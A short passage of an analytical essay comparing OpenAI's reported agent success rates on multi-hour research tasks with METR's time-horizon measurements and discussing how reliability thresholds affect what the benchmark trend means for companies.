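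OpenAI's own figures confirm a large gap, but it is less clear whether the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the typical task in each group took 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Both are far below the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6 in February, but the horizon doubled about every five months, which is faster than METR's long-run trend. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is about 80% reliability, and OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly at that level. The benchmark trend could therefore become increasingly misleading for a company that needs its agents to succeed four times out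 of five. A company that can check the work and discard half of it might only need to allow for a delay.
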